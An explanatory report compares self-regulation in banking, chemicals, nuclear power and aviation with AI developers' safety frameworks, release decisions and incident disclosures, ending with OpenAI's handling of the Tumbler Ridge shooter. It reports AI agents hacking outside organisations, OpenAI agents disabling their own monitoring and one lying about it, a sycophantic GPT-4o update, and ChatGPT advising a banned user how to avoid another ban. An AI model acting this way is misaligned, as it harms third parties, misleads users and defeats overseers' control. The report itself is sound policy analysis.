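Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks prefer to hold less of it. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank needed. AI safety frameworks are similar in that a company's own finding about a risk determines how much costly protection it must provide.

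Supervisors had to approve every model, and they often waited for more data first. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used these delays to test whether the banks' estimates were honest. Two large banks might lend to the same firm in the same year, one with the relevant model approved and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of defaulting, but the estimate affected how much capital a bank needed only if its model had been approved.

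Banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected required capital than when they did not. For a typical borrower, this difference reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Behn and colleagues also calculated that the capital required for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher if the banks had used the actual default rates.

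The financial crisis that began soon after the reform probably does not explain why the banks' risk estimates were too low. The estimates were too low in every year up to 2012, including the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for other loans did not have this bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, so they seem to have known that these loans were risky.

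The understatement was greatest for loans that banks made after the reform. When an existing loan came under the new rules, the bank's estimate for that borrower did not suddenly fall, so banks did not necessarily falsify any numbers. Behn and colleagues compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The understatement was also worse at banks that were short of capital, and under the version of the rules that gave banks the most discretion.

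An AI developer's risk estimates could drift in the same way. Its staff choose which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and which score counts as a warning. Each choice might be defensible, yet together they could lead the developer to conclude too often that a model is below the threshold. The German supervisors examined the banks' models in advance and did not prevent the drift, so a regulator that approved a developer's test methods could not assume that the results would be accurate. The regulator would also be less likely to discover errors. A bank regulator can check predictions against the thousands of defaults in a bad year, but AI catastrophes are too rare for such a check.

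### The chemical industry's voluntary code

American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public trust in the industry had fallen during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so every company had a reason to want the others to improve.

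The industry's trade association made all its members adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the grade. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had not expelled any company for failing to meet the codes.

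King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the federal government. They studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies with worse records than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members.

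Members improved more slowly in the simpler comparisons, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The evidence that the programme failed to help its members is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed their improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, and the study did not measure accidents. The programme may also have put pressure on non-members, since their rate of improvement rose after 1990. If so, comparing the two groups would hide some of the programme's benefit.

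Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half during the study period, so a company in the programme could have truthfully announced a large improvement since joining, even if the programme had done nothing to cause it. AI developers' reports of progress under their own frameworks have the same weakness unless someone compares those developers with companies that made no such commitments.

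King and Lenox think some companies used membership as cover, since a company with a poor record could adopt the codes on paper and look much like a careful one. The industry later changed the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

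### When plans and promises change behaviour

Responsible Care was voluntary, but some American states have required factories to plan how they will reduce pollution. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied such laws, a form of management-based regulation, in 14 states. Each plant had to review how it used toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for using or releasing less. Using data on about 31,000 plants, Bennear found that those under the laws had larger drops in toxic releases than other plants and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

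This is encouraging for laws of the same type, such as California's SB 53. The states that passed planning laws may have differed from other states in ways that also reduced pollution, though Bennear could follow the same plants over time. A more serious problem for the comparison with AI is that planning can save a factory money. A manager who has to trace where a solvent goes may find that the plant is wasting it, but an AI developer that studies its model's dangerous abilities will seldom find savings of that kind.

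*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

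These two results are compatible. A company that makes a promise to avoid an immediate penalty may want only to satisfy the official who threatened it. Close inspection makes it harder for any company to neglect its promise unnoticed and reassures careful companies that competitors are not saving money by cheating. Short and Toffel did not assign inspections at random, so some other difference between facilities may explain part of the pattern.

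Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a history of breaking the law were much less likely to keep their commitments, so voluntary commitments are least useful for the companies that most need to change. They conclude that self-regulation can usefully supplement legal penalties but cannot replace them.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The most admired example of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The institute sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credits it with much of the great improvement in nuclear safety that followed.

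The institute has far more power over its members than the chemical association had. It gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps its reports confidential. James Ellis, its former chief executive, lists pressure from other companies and the effect on insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account. If a company does not correct a problem, the institute can take it to the company's board. Wallace adds in a presentation on the institute that its pressure can lead to leadership changes or even a plant shutdown. Some members resisted during the first five years, and the industry responded by giving the institute more authority.

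Companies accepted this partly because American law makes them pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Suppose the limit is $150 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could then lose $1.5 billion because of a mistake at someone else's plant. If the chance of an accident that large is 1 percent a year, the company's expected loss is $15 million a year. Inspections that halve the chance are worth $7.5 million a year to that company alone, so it has reason to help pay for them and to insist that other companies cooperate.

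American nuclear plants would also find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to the institute, according to Devanney, a harsh critic of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates them.

Unlike the institute, the NRC can close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They also cite Rees' description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry was also small, and regulation limited competition, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. One of the commission's chairmen said the new body would supplement strong federal regulation, according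 to Claims Journal (2010).

The official regulator may have been weaker than this account suggests. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If so, the institute deserves more of the credit, or the industry was partly lucky. The report also quotes a statement that the NRC had put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. If that was right, the industry had an even chance of avoiding one without improving. No study has compared similar nuclear plants with and without the institute, so the evidence for its success is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

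### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the work on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that these "authorized representatives" at Boeing had inherent conflicts of interest. Boeing paid them and wanted the 737 MAX in service quickly.

The aircraft had new software, known as MCAS, that could push its nose down without any command from the pilot. In October 2018 and March 2019 the software helped force two aircraft into fatal dives, killing 346 people. The committee's later investigation found that important information about MCAS had not reached the FAA:

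- In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS when it activated unexpectedly. Business Jet Traveler notes that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.
- The test pilot had found the result "catastrophic", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Boeing did not give this test data to the FAA, and it did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed.
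- In several cases, Boeing's authorised representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer.

The law did not require Boeing to share the simulator result. The committee called Boeing's silence inexcusable and thought the case showed that disclosure should be mandatory. Someone inside Boeing had found the danger, but the regulator relied on the company to choose what was relevant and never learned about it. An AI developer that sends officials a summary of its tests could likewise leave out the most worrying result.

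FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), so the agency might have made the wrong decision even with complete information. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report, and because it started from two crashes, it cannot show how often delegated certification goes wrong. The FAA had delegated such work for decades, during which flying became much safer.

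### What AI developers have and what they lack

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who had earlier studied the chemical industry, names three things that successful self-regulation has in common: pressure from government or campaign groups, impartial checks on whether members comply, and a forum where members can change the rules. The cases above suggest a more specific list.

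| Condition | Evidence | Do AI developers meet it? (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses and pays the checker | Gujarat's auditors became far more honest | No. Companies generally choose and pay their own auditors |
| Outsiders repeat some of the company's measurements | Gujarat had random rechecks; Responsible Care had none | Partly. Outside evaluators test some models, often by invitation |
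| The regulator sees the underlying evidence | Boeing kept crucial test data from the FAA | Mostly not. California receives summaries |
| An authority can impose serious penalties | Gujarat could cut off a plant's utilities; the NRC could close a reactor | Partly. EU fines can be large, but American state fines are small |
| Companies pay for one another's accidents | Nuclear operators share liability | No |
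| There are few companies to watch | The nuclear industry was small | Yes |

Illinois will require audits from 2028, but this will only partly solve the problem with auditors, because developers will still hire their own auditors, who may hope to be hired again. Gujarat's reform removed that motive by no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

Like chemical companies after Bhopal, AI developers could all lose public trust if one of them caused a disaster. But Responsible Care suggests that a shared reputation is not enough to make self-checking work. To copy the nuclear arrangement, legislators would have to make each developer contribute when a competitor could not pay for a catastrophe its model caused. Each developer would then have a financial reason to want strict inspections of the others. However, developers compete much harder than the nuclear operators did and might not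 trust a rival's engineers with their secrets. Competition law could also limit how far they may punish one another.

The Gujarat method would be easiest to apply to tests of what a model can do. A regulator could pick a random fifth of a developer's tests, have an independent team repeat them on the same model, and pay both teams in a way that rewarded accuracy. The developer would have to give the independent team enough computing power and a version of the model without safeguards. Rechecking whether the safeguards were good enough for release would be harder. An independent team could try to break them, but a failed attempt would show only that this team had not found a way through in the time it had.

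## What developers' release and incident decisions show

Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests behind a developer's safety decisions, so most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from the companies' explanations and their critics' replies. Critics usually complain that a company broke a promise, for example by skipping a test its own policy requires, but whether a company followed its policy doesn't determine whether the model it released is harmful. A developer can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it before it applies, even if the new rule is worse.

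### Caution over Claude Opus 4

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, competitors were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, he told staff to take the time they needed to test the model rigorously. After almost a week they concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

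In May 2025, after testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced that it had not yet determined whether the model required AI Safety Level 3 protections under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), but applied them anyway. At the time, the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A Level 2 model could give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A Level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one, so it needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

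The policy was partly responsible for this. It required the higher level for any model that staff had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, so the higher level applied in cases of doubt. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had also started work on the safeguards early, when its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them.

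It remained unclear whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards either. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The decision was correct by the policy's own standard, since staff had not ruled the danger out. It may also have been sensible, because even a small chance of danger can justify safeguards whose burden is much smaller than the harm they would prevent.

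Karnofsky also credits the policy with advancing Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. These defenses require cooperation from many departments that have other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without something like the RSP. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

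Critics of the launch also pointed to Anthropic's 2023 promise to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done so when Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and the company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for Level 4. That policy no longer included the tests Anthropic had promised in 2023, which were meant to warn it when a model was getting close to Level 4. Anthropic did not break this rule, because it had changed it before the launch. However, its main list of revisions did not mention the change, which appeared only in a marked-up copy linked from the same page. The missing tests have little bearing on whether Opus 4 was safe to release, but they matter more for later models, which were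 more likely to approach Level 4.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry must slow down enough to proceed safely. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

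Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents all these measures as experiments that Anthropic may not continue.

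Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the training delay to have little effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Keeping up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research would have a larger effect, postponing the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

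These estimates measure how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, whereas Anthropic wanted the six weeks for specific improvements. A delay that postponed those capabilities by only two days could still be worthwhile if better security stopped someone from stealing the model, and a much longer delay could achieve nothing if staff used it badly.

Outsiders can't easily check either the delay or the improvements. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because the company's share prospectus had already disclosed one of more than a month in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The best public evidence for this internal decision therefore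 comes from a document that external law required. The post also notes that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, so the delay did not hold up that quarter's products. An earlier hold probably set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that keeping the model Mythos back from February to June had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In September, after earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had already told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which could make claims about pacing easier to check. But the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither company has given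 the evaluators the full employee-like access it promised.

### Three disputed releases

No rule required Anthropic's delay. In her review for the Midas Project, Gallagher describes three other cases in which a company released a model despite a rule that appeared to apply.

| Release | The company's own rule | What critics object to | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI rated the model High but did not appear to have those safeguards in place | The wording is ambiguous, and the rule covers only models that can also work alone for long periods |
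| Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google, February 2026) | A material increase in performance calls for new evaluations | Google pointed to evaluations of an earlier model | Deep Think ran on that earlier model, and additional evaluations confirmed it was safe |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | xAI may not deploy a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK | The model scored 71.9 percent | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |

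The safeguards at issue in OpenAI's case are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level. OpenAI also had no robust way to measure whether the model could work alone for long periods. Despite similar uncertainty about both abilities, it assumed the worst only about the model's hacking skill.

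According to Fortune's February 2026 report, OpenAI set out its reading of the rule in the safety report it published with the model, so it clarified the rule as it applied it. Adler and Mowshowitz both concluded that the original wording was clear. If they are right, OpenAI broke its own framework, which California's SB 53 forbids. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged this violation, but the attorney general would have to prove it in court. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, experts questioned whether the company had properly put the same kind of safeguard in place for models that its own staff use on a large scale. Fortune's report that month still described the February complaint as a claim by safety experts that OpenAI disputed.

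Even if OpenAI broke the rule, that would not prove it should have withheld GPT-5.3-Codex. The model may have been safe enough without the extra protection if it could not work alone for long. The disagreement is about who should decide how to handle the uncertainty when nobody can measure how long the model can work alone. The framework left that decision to OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

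Whether Google's existing safety evaluations covered the updated Deep Think depends on which model it ran on, and only Google can confirm that. Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, scored 84.6 percent on a set of reasoning problems on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. The longer reasoning may account for part of this gain. Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. When asked again, it said it had also carried out additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

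Gallagher's evidence is consistent with Google having done its additional tests either before or after the launch. If it tested before, it may have followed its rule and made an accurate decision, and its only fault was to give the public a misleading account for a week. If it tested afterwards, users had a model that week that nobody had properly evaluated.

The xAI case is the clearest breach, because the rule set a numerical limit. xAI had published that limit only a week before it released Grok Code Fast 1, in a framework that was six months late by the company's own deadline. A test of whether a chatbot lies may reveal little about a model that writes code, as xAI argues, but in that case it should have written the exception into the rule before relying on it. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding models, since they often act on their own.

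A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit of 50. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score by about 3 percentage points in either direction. That is too little to explain a score of 71.9 percent, but enough that a score of 49 would not establish that the model's true rate was below 50. To be reasonably sure of that, a developer would have to require a score of about 47 or less.

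Gallagher does not trace any harm to these three releases. The releases are good evidence that developers interpret their own rules leniently when a launch depends on it, but much weaker evidence of how often developers release dangerous models.

### An error that OpenAI admitted

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a rare case in which a developer said plainly that it had made the wrong decision. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

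Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their doubts. It released the update because the other signals were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

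The favourable signals were weak evidence because people tend to like flattery. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that 90 percent of sycophantic updates do well in a user trial, compared with 80 percent of sound ones. A good trial result then leaves the chance of sycophancy at about 11 percent, almost unchanged. Now suppose that expert testers object to 60 percent of sycophantic updates and only 10 percent of sound ones. If the trial goes well but the testers object, the chance of sycophancy is

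(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.43

The testers' vague unease would deserve far more weight than the trial, even though the trial produced numbers and they did not.

OpenAI does not appear to have broken any rule here, since its launch checks did not cover sycophancy. It made the wrong decision under its existing rules, then changed them. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. In September 2026 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt suggests that staff concerns now have more influence on its release decisions, at least when they involve faults that customers would also notice.

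OpenAI discovered its mistake quickly because millions of people could see the flattery. Few users would notice if a company had wrongly cleared a model that could help make a weapon.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, before the commitment had forced it to do anything. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says he had pushed for the change for about a year. The next thresholds in the old RSP concerned more dangerous weapons and the automation of AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood these thresholds to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing or nearly pausing, perhaps for years.

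This prospect created the pressure, described earlier, to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky also felt pressure to conclude that the safeguards were on track. He thought the public would gain little if Anthropic paused alone, because competitors would carry on. He denies that the pressure led to unreasonable decisions.

The break-even rule shows how strong such pressure could be. In the earlier example, where delay cost $10 million and a dangerous release $990 million, a developer should act on a 1 percent chance of danger. Suppose that declaring a model dangerous also triggered a pause costing $10 billion. The break-even probability would rise to about

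10,000 / (10,000 + 990) ≈ 0.91

A developer that let this cost influence its judgment would declare the threshold crossed only when it was 91 percent sure.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible partly because it reflects badly on his employer. His denial that it led to bad decisions is weaker evidence, since people who reason towards a convenient conclusion seldom notice doing so. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 gives the denial some support, because the company accepted expensive safeguards on uncertain evidence. But it already had those safeguards, so it could accept them without stopping work. To test the denial properly, outsiders would need to read the results and internal arguments behind each later decision that a model was below a threshold.

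Karnofsky gives several reasons for the change besides this pressure. He had concluded that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. Protection against jailbreaks had been such a target, but the security that the next level seemed to require was so remote that staff could either bet on approaches unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor persuade anyone that they are dangerous. A company that paused alone during that period might appear to be raising a false alarm. According to GovAI, Anthropic's own main argument is that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not.

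The new policy divides what the old one did into three parts. Anthropic recommends standards for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them if other companies don't. It publishes Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are, regardless of what it finds. It also publishes a Roadmap of safety goals that it considers achievable. Missing a goal would embarrass the company and annoy its managers, but would not require it to pause. Karnofsky concedes that the policy does not ensure that any of these documents are good, and he relies on outsiders to compare them with those of other companies.

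Critics regarded the change as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. The same commenter argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the RSP. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the abandoned commitments included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

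Karnofsky replies that he never saw the policy as a promise to pause alone. He points to METR's 2023 proposal, which suggested that developers reserve the right to continue if their rivals did. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people a different impression. Anthropic says the policy is voluntary and was always intended to be a living document. On the policy's own terms, then, the company changed a rule without breaking it. That doesn't help people who relied on what employees told them, and the change confirms a prediction that Gallagher quotes from Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

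Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed its next training run. This is some evidence that a company can slow down without a rule requiring it to. But Anthropic chose a delay of weeks, when the old policy might have required a pause of years.

### Deciding what to disclose

During 2026 developers also had to decide what to report about what their models had already done. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it did not name. KTVU reports that staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Mashaw recommended a similar check of completed work for unnoticed errors at benefits agencies, but a small sample would probably have missed the break-ins here. If each happened in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about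 a 2 percent chance of including any of them.

Google took longer to tell the public. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Those dates don't show when the three companies found out. If Google told them promptly, it delayed telling only the public, which is less serious than leaving a victim unaware that its passwords are compromised.

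Some of these incidents happened because of mistakes in the tests themselves, and testing by outside firms can create this risk too. While an outside firm, Irregular, was testing Meta's model Muse, what Meta called a "misconfiguration" gave the model access to the internet, and it hacked another company.

OpenAI has published the most cases, with 19 by mid-October according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, most of them from May or June. In two cases the company described that month, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company said this could be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI's decision to volunteer this suggests it was not trying only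 to protect its reputation.

In the worst delay, the Australian government did not hear until September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor.

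Either of two faults could explain the three-month delay. If OpenAI did not notice the breach until September and reported it at once, its monitoring was poor but its decision to report was correct. If staff knew in June and judged the breach too minor to mention, they made a false clearance, as OpenAI officials may also have done with the German wiki. The breach's small direct effects would not excuse the failure to report it, because only the Australian government could check what the agent might have reached, and it could not start until it knew. OpenAI has since tightened its disclosure rules, but they set no deadline for complex cases, and a breach of a government system might well count as one.

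### Scores for the frameworks

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the companies had written clearer rules. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework the highest score of the twelve, 34 percent, and Cohere's the lowest, 8 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by using practices that already exist.

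| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow those practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers, a serious weakness after a year in which agents broke into systems that nobody had meant them to touch.

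Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They note that without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against competitors' models. If each company may take as much risk as its rivals have, they can all lower their standards without breaking a rule.

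The scores describe the documents as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote the top-scoring policy. They involve some subjective judgment, and they record whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. xAI's limit on dishonesty was much more precise than OpenAI's wording about autonomy. That precision did not make xAI's decision more accurate, since it still released a model that exceeded the limit, but anyone who read the test score could see that it had done so. OpenAI's critics, by contrast, had to argue about what the company's rule meant.

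## Deciding when to report a dangerous user: the Tumbler Ridge case

Outsiders seldom hear about referral decisions, in which a developer chooses whether to report a user to the police. They know a good deal about one because a user whom OpenAI had banned but not reported later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI applied its own threshold for reporting, and the plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits now argue that the law required it to do more.

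### What happened and what people dispute

OpenAI and the police agree on the outline of events. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

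On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

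Journalists have added details from anonymous sources and from chats they have seen. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. According to The Straits Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on shooting suspect’s ChatGPT use*, which relays that report, roughly a dozen employees debated the case and some urged the company to contact the police. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), the user later discussed the ban with ChatGPT, saying that she had named a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but that the scenario was not real. ChatGPT advised her how to avoid another ban, and she kept discussing violence with it until the day of the attack.

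Families of seven victims sued in April, and thirty people who were present at the shooting sued in September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports their allegations that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified the decision. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

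Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations concerns play no role.

The right remedy depends on which account of the decision is true. If the plaintiffs are right, trained staff reached the correct answer and someone with other priorities overruled them, so giving the investigators more independence would have made the decision more accurate. If Kwon is right, the responsible teams applied a threshold that this case did not meet, and more independence might have changed nothing. It is also possible that some investigators argued for a referral and lost to colleagues whose reasons had nothing to do with publicity. No court has yet made a finding on what happened.

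### How OpenAI set its threshold

After the attack, OpenAI said it refers a user to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. It had published similar wording in August 2025, two months after the ban, in *Helping people when they need it most*. That post said that a small team reviewed users who seemed to be planning harm, and that the company "may refer" a case to the police if the threat was imminent.

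The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026 that executives had met in the summer of 2025 and gone through about ten cases to arrive at the company's criteria. The newspaper put referrals at 15 to 30 a year. Going through real cases is a sensible way to find out where reviewers disagree and which words in a rule confuse them. But ten cases, even if executives chose the most worrying ones, are not enough to estimate how often a rule goes wrong or how many harmless people a looser rule would catch.

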